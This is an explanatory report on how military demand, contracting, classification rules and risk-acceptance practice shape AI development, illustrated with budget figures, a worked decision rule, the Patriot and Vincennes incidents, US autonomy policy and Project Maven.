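# Defence demand as a driver of AI development: risk tolerance, long contracts, sensor data and state-sponsored systems

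## How armed forces pay for and obtain AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search drone footage for vehicles, steer uncrewed aircraft and boats, predict engine failures and draft staff papers. They build little of this software themselves and mostly pay universities, arms makers and technology companies to invent or adapt it. Defence demand means everything that armed forces and intelligence agencies ask for and pay for in this way, from basic research to finished systems. The customer with the fullest public record is the US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War.

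Nobody outside the Pentagon can say exactly what it spends on AI, because AI sits inside systems that the budget lists under other headings, and intelligence agencies keep part or all of their spending secret (Toh and Ayoub, 2026, *The Business of Military AI*). For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems", which includes a lot of hardware but leaves out AI for maintenance and supply. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, put the previous year's request for AI at about $1.8 billion, but the two figures cover different things, so the difference between them is a poor measure of growth.

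### The claim and its rival

A common argument holds that military customers drive AI development in ways that commercial buyers cannot. Armed forces will field a system that sometimes fails, because going without it may mean losing lives or a battle, whereas a hospital or a bank would fear lawsuits. Armed forces will also pay for one complex system over many years, starting long before it works. They hold recordings that no company can buy, such as radar returns from foreign aircraft and years of drone video. A customer in that position has reason to direct, fund or own AI systems as well as buy finished products.

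Toh and Ayoub trace the page ranking in Google's search engine to research the Pentagon funded for intelligence agencies, and Apple's assistant Siri to a 2002 military programme. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War asks for $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", mainly computing centres that the government would own. It argues that buying scattered clusters of AI chips as needs arise is "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable".

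The rival claim is that commercial firms now lead and the military is a late and fairly small customer. Much of the support for it comes from the US government. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In its announcement CDAO (2025) credited such companies with leading "development of the most advanced AI models and technologies" and described its own approach as "commercial-first". Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and may develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The memorandum also contains an order to close the gap between the models available to national security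 staff and the more advanced ones the public can use, which suggests that the armed forces are not setting the pace.

The four contracts of July 2025 are each worth at most $200 million. Lackey (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the new, privately financed defence technology companies receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars. (Lackey works for one of these companies, Onebrief, and is arguing for a larger share.) A company that wants to build the best general-purpose model therefore seeks its revenue from businesses and consumers, and the armed forces get a version of the model those customers funded.

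### Buyers and suppliers

CDAO's job is to speed up the Pentagon's use of data and AI, while the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky research years ahead of any use. Two specialist suppliers are Palantir, which sells software that merges data from many sources and helps commanders choose targets, and Anduril, which sells drones, surveillance towers and the software that connects them. Both are growing fast from a low base. By Toh and Ayoub's count, Palantir earned $903 million in defence revenue in fiscal 2025 and Anduril $912 million, against $76 billion for Lockheed Martin, the largest traditional contractor. The frontier model companies sell the Pentagon adapted versions of their existing products.

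Other countries obtain military AI differently. Ukraine's government runs Brave1, which connects front-line units with drone and software makers. Israel's defence ministry funds companies through its research directorate, and the country's military intelligence also writes software in-house, notably in Unit 8200. China's People's Liberation Army draws on state-owned arms groups, universities and private firms under a policy called military-civil fusion. European defence ministries mostly buy separately, though the European Defence Fund provides some joint research funding. The German company Helsing is among Europe's best-known defence AI specialists.

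### From a research grant to a line in the budget

Suppose DARPA gives a university laboratory a three-year, $2 million grant to work on its idea for software that recognises vehicles in drone video. A research grant pays for knowledge, so at the end the laboratory owes only published papers, some code and a demonstration, probably on publicly available footage. Two of the researchers then start a company.

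The company's next step is a prototype agreement, a flexible contract for a trial system. US law calls this an "other transaction". According to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), such agreements fall outside the standard federal buying rules, which makes them attractive to firms that have never sold to the military. DARPA first received the power to use them in 1989. Since a change in the law for fiscal 2015, a successful prototype can lead to a production award without a new competition. This is valuable to a small company because a larger rival cannot underbid it once the software works.

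To qualify, a project must meet at least one of the conditions listed in the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, an official guide for buyers. One condition, which the start-up easily meets, is that a firm new to defence work plays a significant part. Another is that sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress, Pentagon leaders must also declare in writing that a prototype project above $500 million, or follow-on production above $100 million, is essential to national security, and must inform Congress.

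If the start-up's agreement has a contract ceiling of $40 million, the press release will give that number, but a ceiling is only the most the customer may spend. On the day of signing, the Pentagon might commit $5 million for the first year's work. That $5 million is obligated money, which the government is legally bound to pay, and the other $35 million may never arrive. The Pentagon's main cloud computing contract, signed in 2022 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, has a ceiling of $9 billion, but Toh and Ayoub report that the department had awarded only $1 billion of it by early 2026.

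Many prototypes do not reach production. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that in fiscal 2024 the Pentagon obligated over $16 billion on prototype agreements and about $2 billion on production agreements of the same flexible type. The gap overstates the drop-off, because a successful prototype can also go into production under a standard contract. The Pentagon does not know how many of its prototypes have led to production, so the size of the overstatement is unclear.

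If the drone-video software does well in trials and a branch of the armed forces wants to keep it, it may become a program of record. It would then have its own line in the multi-year budget plan, a permanent office, a manager, and money set aside for training and repairs. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to recognise objects in drone footage, began as a pilot in 2017 and has since become a program of record.

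The manager of a new Pentagon AI programme will probably follow the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's standard route for buying software, which requires a set of written strategies and then frequent releases. Lugo and Davis tested how well this route suits AI by taking two invented programmes through its planning stage, one for AI and one for ordinary software. They found that the guidance worked for security and modular design, but was weak or missing on the quality of training data, when to retrain a model and what to do when performance drifts. Supplementary documents fill some of these gaps, so how much guidance a manager has depends largely on which of them he or she has read.

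Items in the plan still need money from Congress, which votes annual appropriations for a fiscal year that runs from 1 October to 30 September. Funds for most equipment remain available for three years, and those for ships for five, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on procurement. Funds for software usually last only one year. Lackey points out that commands mostly buy AI tools from their operating funds, where the tools compete with training and maintenance, and that the 2026 war with Iran drained those accounts months before the year ended.

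Congress also usually misses the October deadline for approving annual spending. It then passes a continuing resolution, which holds spending at the previous year's level and typically bars new programmes from starting. Hadley (2026), in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, reports that fiscal 2027 began this way, with stopgap funding until 11 December 2026, the 38th such start in 50 years. If the drone-video software was due to enter production in fiscal 2027, the company has had to pay its engineers from its own savings this autumn.

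Budget requests can be even further from actual funding. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The rest, like the $46 billion for government-owned computing, depended on a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In mid-October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for the drone money, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion of requested one-time money, across all kinds of weapons, into regular funding, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. A headline figure for military AI may be a request, an appropriation, a ceiling or an obligation,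 and only an obligation binds the government to pay.

### Secrecy and permission to run

The laboratory trained its first model on public footage. The military's own video is more sensitive because it can reveal where a drone flew and how much detail its camera captures. US rules set three levels of classification, based on how much the release of information would harm national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. Several hundred designated officials make the original classification decisions, and everyone else copies their markings onto new material.

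Officials often err towards secrecy. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes an October 2026 memorandum in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that faulty classification was "trapping vital data in stovepipes", meaning separate stores whose owners do not share them. Someone assembling training data may therefore be unable to get useful footage held by another office, or may not know it exists.

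The start-up's engineers need security clearances to see Secret video, which the government grants after investigating each person's background. Each engineer must also have a "need to know", meaning that the job requires this particular information. The most sensitive material is divided into compartments, each with its own list of approved people, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance may still have no access to footage from one unusual sensor. Former colleagues at the university, some of them foreign citizens, drop out of the work at this point.

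Software also needs an authority to operate before it can run on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. The company must show how it controls access, patches flaws and records activity, and a named official weighs the remaining security risk before signing. A major change to the software usually requires another review, but Lugo and Davis describe a newer, continuous form of the authority intended to suit frequent releases. Both forms cover the risk of break-ins and leaks. The military decides whether a system works through separate trials, called test and evaluation, which would check, for example, whether a model can tell a tank from a tractor. Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok both won certification for classified systems, Claude before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use.

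### Three kinds of military AI

The drone-video software is a recognition model, which labels what it finds in images, radar returns or sound. Such models learn from labelled data, which are recordings that people have marked with the correct answer. Testers run the model on new recordings and count the misses and false alarms. The result holds only for similar conditions. A model trained on summer desert footage may do badly over snow, or when the enemy covers vehicles with nets. Engineers call this difference between training and use distribution shift. No test can cover every condition, because nobody can record them all in advance.

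Autonomy software steers a vehicle or weapon, and sometimes selects what to strike. The Air Force forecasts spending $8.9 billion between 2025 and 2029 on one programme that uses it, to build drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Developers train this software on flight logs, simulator runs and recordings of human pilots. Old recordings are of limited use for testing it, because each turn the aircraft makes changes what its sensors detect next. Testers need simulators, followed by real flights in wind and under signal jamming. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones from American start-ups did poorly in Ukraine, where fairly basic jamming defeated them.

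Companies train general-purpose language models on enormous collections of mostly public text before the military obtains them. The military then adds its own documents and connects the model to its databases. A summary of an intelligence file has no single right answer to check against, so testers rely on question sets, expert grading of the output, and deliberate attempts to trick the model. Suppliers also release new versions every few months, so earlier test results may not apply to the model now in use.

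Some systems combine different kinds of AI. In a $100 million Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms, one team plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for the drones. Its testers will therefore have to check for misunderstood orders as well as flying errors.

The claim that defence demand drives AI development fits some technologies better than others. Commercial companies lead most clearly in language models, where they bring the data, the computing power and most of the customers. Their lead is much weaker in sonar classifiers and drones that must fly through jamming, because the armed forces own the recordings and may be the only buyer. Drone-video recognition falls between the two. Its methods came largely from civilian research on photographs, but the footage it needs belongs to the military.

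## Why defence customers accept operational risk

Armed forces judge an imperfect system by what would happen without it. An air-defence battery that occasionally mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy can still be worth having if enemy missiles would otherwise kill many more people. This reasoning underlies the claim that military customers will field AI that commercial buyers would reject.

### The decision rule

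Let q0 be the chance of losing whatever the system defends if the armed forces go without it, and q1 the chance of losing it with the system in place. L is the size of that loss. The system can also do harm of its own: e is the chance of a harmful error over the same period, and H is the harm from such an error. Judged on average losses alone, a commander should field the system if

(q0 − q1) × L > e × H

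The left side is the loss that the system prevents on average, and the right side is the loss that it causes.

Suppose a base expects a missile attack in the coming month (all the numbers here are invented). Without automated air defence, there is a 40 percent chance that missiles hit the barracks and kill 50 people. With it, the chance falls to 15 percent, but there is a 2 percent chance that the system shoots down a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. On average, the system saves 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 lives and loses 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. Even if it were certain to shoot down one friendly aircraft, it would still save more than ten lives on balance. Months of extra testing to halve the error rate would save only 0.02 lives a month, which is very little compared with the 12.5 lives the system saves.

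Those figures assume an attack happens. Suppose the chance of an attack in a month is a. Then q0 and q1 shrink in proportion, and the benefit falls to 12.5 × a. The danger to friendly aircraft stays at 0.04, because they fly past every day whether or not there is an attack. The benefit equals the danger when a = 0.0032, or about one attack in 26 years. At a base attacked less often than that, the same system kills more people than it saves.

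A civilian airport is much less likely to be attacked than the base. Suppose the chance of losing the terminal to a missile in a given month is one in 100,000. The benefit cannot exceed q0 × L, so even a perfect system would save at most 0.0005 lives a month. An error would hit an airliner with perhaps 150 people aboard, so the same 2 percent chance of error would kill 3 people a month on average, 6,000 times the largest possible benefit. The airport therefore refuses the system, using the same calculation as the base.

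Tolerance for risk therefore depends on the level of danger, and some civilians also face a lot of it. Regulators let people with fatal illnesses try drugs that they would never allow for a headache. Much military AI has a low q0. A year's delay in software that predicts engine failures or drafts staff papers would not lead to the loss of a barracks. The claim that armed forces tolerate failure is most convincing near the front line and fairly weak in depots and headquarters.

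To apply the rule, planners also have to guess how often attacks will come and estimate e from trials that may not resemble combat. The rule compares the system with having no system, but the real alternative may be the same system with a person approving each shot.

### How the Pentagon grades a hazard

Pentagon engineers follow the Department of Defense's 2012 system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, rather than working out this inequality. The latest version, Change 1, is catalogued as the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A 2024 conference presentation archived by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade body, describes a review that found 62 gaps in the standard, and a plan for a revision F if the services approved one.

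For every hazard, engineers estimate how bad the resulting accident would be and how likely it is. They then reduce the risk as far as they can and ask an official to accept what remains. There are four severity categories. An accident is catastrophic if it kills or permanently disables someone, or costs at least $10 million. It is critical if it causes partial disability, puts three or more people in hospital or costs at least $1 million. A marginal accident costs someone a day's work or at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. (Environmental damage has its own scale.) Severity and probability together give a risk level:

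| Probability of the accident | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

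The numbers are examples that programmes may replace, and they were not chosen very scientifically. According to another presentation in the NDIA archive, a committee picked them, and the one-in-a-million figure came from the munitions field, where it seemed impossible to approach.

Risk acceptance is a formal decision by a named official to field a system despite a known hazard. Pentagon instructions assign that decision according to the level of risk. A programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks, the executive who oversees a group of programmes can accept Serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official can accept High risks. A representative of the troops who will use the system must also agree to any Serious or High risk.

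The air-defence system in the example has a 2 percent chance per month of killing a friendly crew. Measured by the month, a catastrophic accident is therefore "probable", which makes the risk High and requires the most senior official to sign for it. That official can still accept the risk, because the standard defines acceptable risk as what the right official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The matrix has no column for the lives that the system would save, so the left side of the inequality enters only through the official's judgement. The top severity category also starts at one death, so losing a single pilot falls in the same category as losing a full airliner.

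Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out at a measurable rate, as metal does. It fails when an input triggers a mistake in the program, and a new program has no record of past failures from which to calculate a rate. The standard therefore grades each software function by the severity of the worst accident it could cause and by how much control it has over the hazard, from full autonomy, where nobody has time to step in, to none. For the most critical grade, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they don't, the programme has to treat the risk as High. Less critical functions need less work.

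So the grade reflects how carefully people built the software and gives no failure rate. Neural networks fit this scheme badly. A reviewer can read every line of a network's code and learn little about what it will do, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set in training.

Under US and European civil aviation guidance, any failure condition that would destroy an airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so the rate for all such faults together was one in ten million. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 separate ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate by 100.

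Each military programme can count accidents per flight hour, per missile fired, per year or over the life of one item, so the military target of one in a million is not always laxer than the airliner target of one in a billion per flight hour. Counted per flight hour, it is a thousand times laxer. Counted over the life of an aircraft that flies 10,000 hours, it works out at one in ten billion per hour, which is stricter than the airliner target. Civil and military practice differ more clearly when a design misses its target. A civil regulator refuses to certify the airliner, whereas a military programme office can refer the decision to a more senior official.

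### Who bears the cost of an error

H is the harm that the decision-maker counts, which may be less than the harm that occurs. American law widens the gap for suppliers.

David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter pilot, drowned in 1983 after crashing off the coast of Virginia. His father blamed the escape hatch, which opened outwards against the water pressure. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This rule is called the government contractor defence. Designing a hatch means weighing safety against combat performance and cost, and the court did not want juries to second-guess the officials who had made that decision.

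The government contractor defence may suit a mechanical part such as a hatch better than a trained model. An official can approve a drawing of a hatch, but the numbers inside a neural network are set by training, not specified by a designer. A court might well decide that a requirement to "find 95 percent of tanks" is a goal rather than a precise specification.

A recent case limits this protection. In 2016 an employee of the contractor Fluor carried out a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan, and Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded in the blast, sued Fluor for negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*, the question was whether to extend Boyle to a contractor that had broken its contract and disobeyed military orders. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to do so by six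 votes to three. State law is overridden only where the contractor's conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own.

The three dissenters warned that such trials could expose classified material and put commanders on the witness stand, according to the law firm Freshfields. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were expected to rethink their prices and their approach to risk. For an AI company, the ruling probably means that a model the Pentagon examined and approved carries less legal risk than an update the company installed on its own initiative.

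Service members can rarely sue the government, because Feres v. United States (1950) bars claims for injuries that arise from military service. Families receive fixed benefits, which do not rise if the government was careless. When faulty software kills a soldier, the Pentagon does not face the ruinous damages that a hospital could owe for ignoring warnings about a faulty machine.

Uncrewed vehicles reduce H itself. If a drone worth $80,000 crashes into an empty field, the safety standard classes the loss as negligible. Even if such crashes are frequent, the risk is only Medium, and the programme manager can accept it without asking anyone more senior. The same flight software in a crewed aircraft would risk a catastrophic accident. This difference is one reason autonomy reaches cheap drones first.

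A commander deciding whether to field a system may not count the harm to other people. Suppose that a stray interceptor from the air-defence system would also kill 30 villagers. H rises from 2 to 32, and the system is now worth fielding only if the chance of an attack exceeds about 5 percent a month, up from 0.3 percent. Between those figures, it is worth fielding only if the commander leaves out the villagers, and the law of war requires commanders to count them. But US law excludes claims that arise from combat or from events in a foreign country, so compensation for foreign civilians is largely at the government's discretion. The safety standard's definition of an accident covers unintended deaths of people of any nationality, and Hales (2023), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E*, linked that year's change in the standard to the Pentagon's plan for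 reducing civilian harm. In 2025 the Pentagon began to cut back the offices the plan had created.

### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made accepting risk general policy. In the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he told senior leaders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to pursue what its designers and users intend.

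Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that commercial models improve so fast that a slow buyer ends up with old ones. He also argues that units learn by using a system, reporting its faults within days and getting a corrected version. This is the best part of the case, because early fielding can bring e down by exposing the system to conditions that reveal faults it would not show in the laboratory.

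Swarm Forge, one of seven "pace-setting projects", pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, and GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models. Each project has a single leader, reports monthly and had six months to give a first demonstration. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Other orders cover data sharing, testing, the rapid delivery of new models and contract terms that permit "any lawful use". Hegseth asked for measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not for a count of harmful errors.

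He also told staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". In the decision rule, this means assuming a high chance of attack whatever the real chance is. That assumption greatly changes the result for the invented air-defence system. Suppose that three more months of work would cut the error rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, saving 0.03 lives in each later month. If an attack is certain every month, the delay leads to about 37 more deaths, and the better software would need more than a century to save that many lives. If the chance of an attack is one in 200 a month, the delay leads to 0.07 more deaths, and the better software makes up for them in under three months. The assumption of war was true for units that fought Iran later in 2026, but it is a poor guide for an office in Virginia that buys software to sort invoices.

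In June 2026 the White House applied similar reasoning to weapons. Its memorandum NSPM-11 directed the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted in a press release from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened testing or left operators less room for judgement (Gallego, 2026). The objection fits the rule well, because a weapon's errors often harm the side that uses it.

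Scale is another difficulty for Hegseth's argument. When one unit tries a flawed tool, the harm is limited and the developers learn from it, but when three million people receive the same model in the same month, its flaws appear everywhere at once. Developers also can't learn from a failure unless somebody notices it, and a wrong summary of an intelligence file may never be noticed.

### Patriot, Vincennes and the drone trials

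Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system. Its computer classifies radar tracks as aircraft or missiles and, in automatic mode, fires unless the crew stops it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

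The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot's computer mistook the jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the software's criteria were too broad. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and no working link to the headquarters that could have corrected the mistake.

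In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. Batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all of them. But the system was largely automatic, and the army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense against the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but much less in a war with few missiles and 41,000 coalition flights. With about 60 batteries in the field, friendly aircraft passed through Patriot radar coverage up to millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board recommended giving operators more control.

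Fielding Patriot was justified under the decision rule. In 1991 a timing error in its software let a single Iraqi missile hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and kill 28 American soldiers. If just one of the nine missiles in 2003 would otherwise have hit a similar target, Patriot saved more people than the three it killed. The automatic setting is harder to justify. If a person at the invented base had to approve each shot, the delay would raise q1 from 0.15 to 0.17, and the extra check would cut e from 0.02 to 0.005. Automatic fire would then be better only if the chance of an attack were above 3 percent a month. The army could have accepted Patriot's risks and still changed the setting as the threat changed.

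On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and missiles and guides the ship's weapons. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was a fighter descending towards them. Investigators attributed the error to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The year before, two Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark, which had not fired in its own defence.

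So the harmful error came from people misreading the machine's correct output, and e has to cover the crew's errors as well as the software's. The mistake also distorted the captain's view of both sides of the rule. He believed that a fighter on an attack run was likely to destroy his ship, and that the aircraft carried an enemy crew of two rather than 290 civilians.

Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Hencely may not have changed much for such suppliers, since a captain's order to fire is plainly the military's own decision.

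Failures in recent drone trials have done much less damage. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but survived. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats running Anduril software stopped responding to commands in another Navy exercise. Sailors warned afterwards of potential loss of life. Anduril replied that it improves its products by failing in tests.

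The rule for expendable vehicles is reasonable for an empty boat, but it does not cover the people who were working close to these boats, such as a captain in a towing vessel. After the accidents, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The Pentagon's tolerance of failure therefore had limits, even in a programme that leaders wanted to hurry.

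### Where armed forces are cautious

The memorandum of January 2026 created a board to remove barriers, which suggests that the Pentagon does not take risks readily. The most common complaint is about network approvals. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered officials in September to create a single approval process for software that defends bases against drones. The process is meant to cut approval times from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed their tests. Safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies had also delayed such systems.

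Officials have sensible personal reasons to be slow. An official who approves a faulty system can be identified from the signature on file, but nobody traces a successful attack to a request that waited six months for approval. To counter this, Hegseth ordered officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force, as *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described in November. The order puts in writing the left side of the decision rule, which the safety matrix omits. It could also push officials to approve systems too quickly. Many of the bases are in the United States, with civilian aircraft overhead, so a reviewer who takes another week may have a good reason.

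The best-known limit on military AI is Directive 3000.09, which NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update. The last version to take effect before that order, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon stays within set limits of time and area, and that its design reduces the likelihood and consequences of failure. If a later change to the algorithms or intended targets takes the weapon outside the original approval, it must go through the reviews again.

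The directive requires a review of weapons that fire without human approval, with several exceptions, though people often describe it as a ban. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review if they fire only at equipment and an operator can stop them. In these cases, q0 is highest and there is least time to think. The deputy secretary can also waive the review altogether in cases of urgent military need. The definition of failure follows the same logic as the decision rule, since officials must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". When this version came out, Breaking Defense reported that it clarified the process without adding major new limits.

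The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and software that is not itself a weapon. A model that recommends targets to a human officer can therefore be exempt from the senior review, however much the officer relies on its recommendations. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The update was due in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

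Commanders can also decline to use a tool they have been given. In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots, small tracked vehicles with machine guns, to Iraq. Although the robots had passed safety certification and a soldier controlled every shot, troops kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, and they never fired in combat. Engineers had seen unintended movements during earlier tests, and no officer wanted to be the first to have a robot's gun turn the wrong way. Under the decision rule, keeping the robots off patrol may have been a mistake, since a robot could have spared a soldier. But the officers knew far less about the robots than about the patrols, so they had little basis for estimating e.

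Some military officers support adopting AI systems that they do not trust. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, reported this in 2023 after surveying officers at two American war colleges. He also reported that the officers trusted AI more when a human supervised it.

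## How long contracts sustain development, and where they fail to

Military AI can be expensive to develop and hard to sell to anyone but the military. Only the armed forces and their allies want a program that recognises enemy radars, for example, so whether a company develops one depends on how long it expects the military to keep paying.

### An invented investment

Suppose a company spends $300 million developing a system, all before the first sale. The Pentagon then pays it $80 million a year, net of running costs, for five years, or $400 million in total. But money received later is worth less than money today, because the company has to pay its lenders and investors while it waits. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $80 million received after t years is worth $80 million / 1.1^t today.

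If the Pentagon guarantees all five payments, they are together worth about $303 million today, slightly more than the cost of development, so the company invests. If the Pentagon instead promises only the first year, and each renewal has a 70 percent chance, the contract has a 24 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of surviving the four renewals needed to reach its fifth year.

| Year | Value today if guaranteed ($ million) | Chance that the contract is still running | Expected value today ($ million) |
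|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7 | 100% | 72.7 |
| 2 | 66.1 | 70% | 46.3 |
| 3 | 60.1 | 49% | 29.5 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 34% | 18.7 |
| 5 | 49.7 | 24% | 11.9 |
| Total | about 303 | | about 179 |

The expected income is now worth about $179 million, $121 million less than the system costs, so the company does not invest. The margin in the guaranteed case is so small that even a 99 percent chance of each renewal would leave the company about $2 million short.

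The Pentagon could make up for the uncertainty by paying about $134 million a year, two-thirds more than under the guaranteed contract. It could also pay $121 million of the development cost, which is how research grants and prototype agreements help. If the company could count on $32 million a year from civilian customers, it would likewise go ahead despite the risk of losing the Pentagon's business.

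Few real contracts are as firm as the guaranteed one in the example. The US government can normally end a contract whenever it likes, and the supplier then recovers its costs to date but not the profit it expected from later years. Multiyear procurement comes closest to a guarantee. Congress lets the Pentagon sign for several years of purchases at once, and the supplier receives a payment if a later budget drops them. The Senate Appropriations Committee wants to spend $40.6 billion in fiscal 2027 on new multiyear contracts for nine types of missile and rocket. According to its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, such contracts suit programmes with a mature design and proven production. Much new AI has neither, so its developers usually work under contracts with weaker guarantees.

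### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against military work, and Palantir soon took over as the main supplier, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Google could leave because military work was a tiny part of its business, and suppliers can often end a commitment easily when the customer can too.

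Maven grew from software that labels objects in video into a wider programme. Its best-known product, Maven Smart System, is a map-based display that combines data from many sensors, marks possible targets, and suggests which aircraft or other weapon could strike them. In 2022 the Pentagon divided responsibility for Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery, and CDAO, which paid for the software licences.

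In May 2024 Palantir received a five-year contract for Maven Smart System with a ceiling of $480 million, initially for five major military commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, as reported in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*. Maven then had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. But an Army official said, "No acquisition decisions have been made," and explained that the increase was meant to shorten the wait for future licences.

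The system then played a large part in the 2026 war with Iran, where CSIS credits it with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a program of record. Feinberg wrote that this status "will provide the stable funding and resourcing necessary" for development and use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). He gave CDAO 30 days to take over full responsibility. He also asked the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, to consider housing Maven permanently in a new office for linking the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services.

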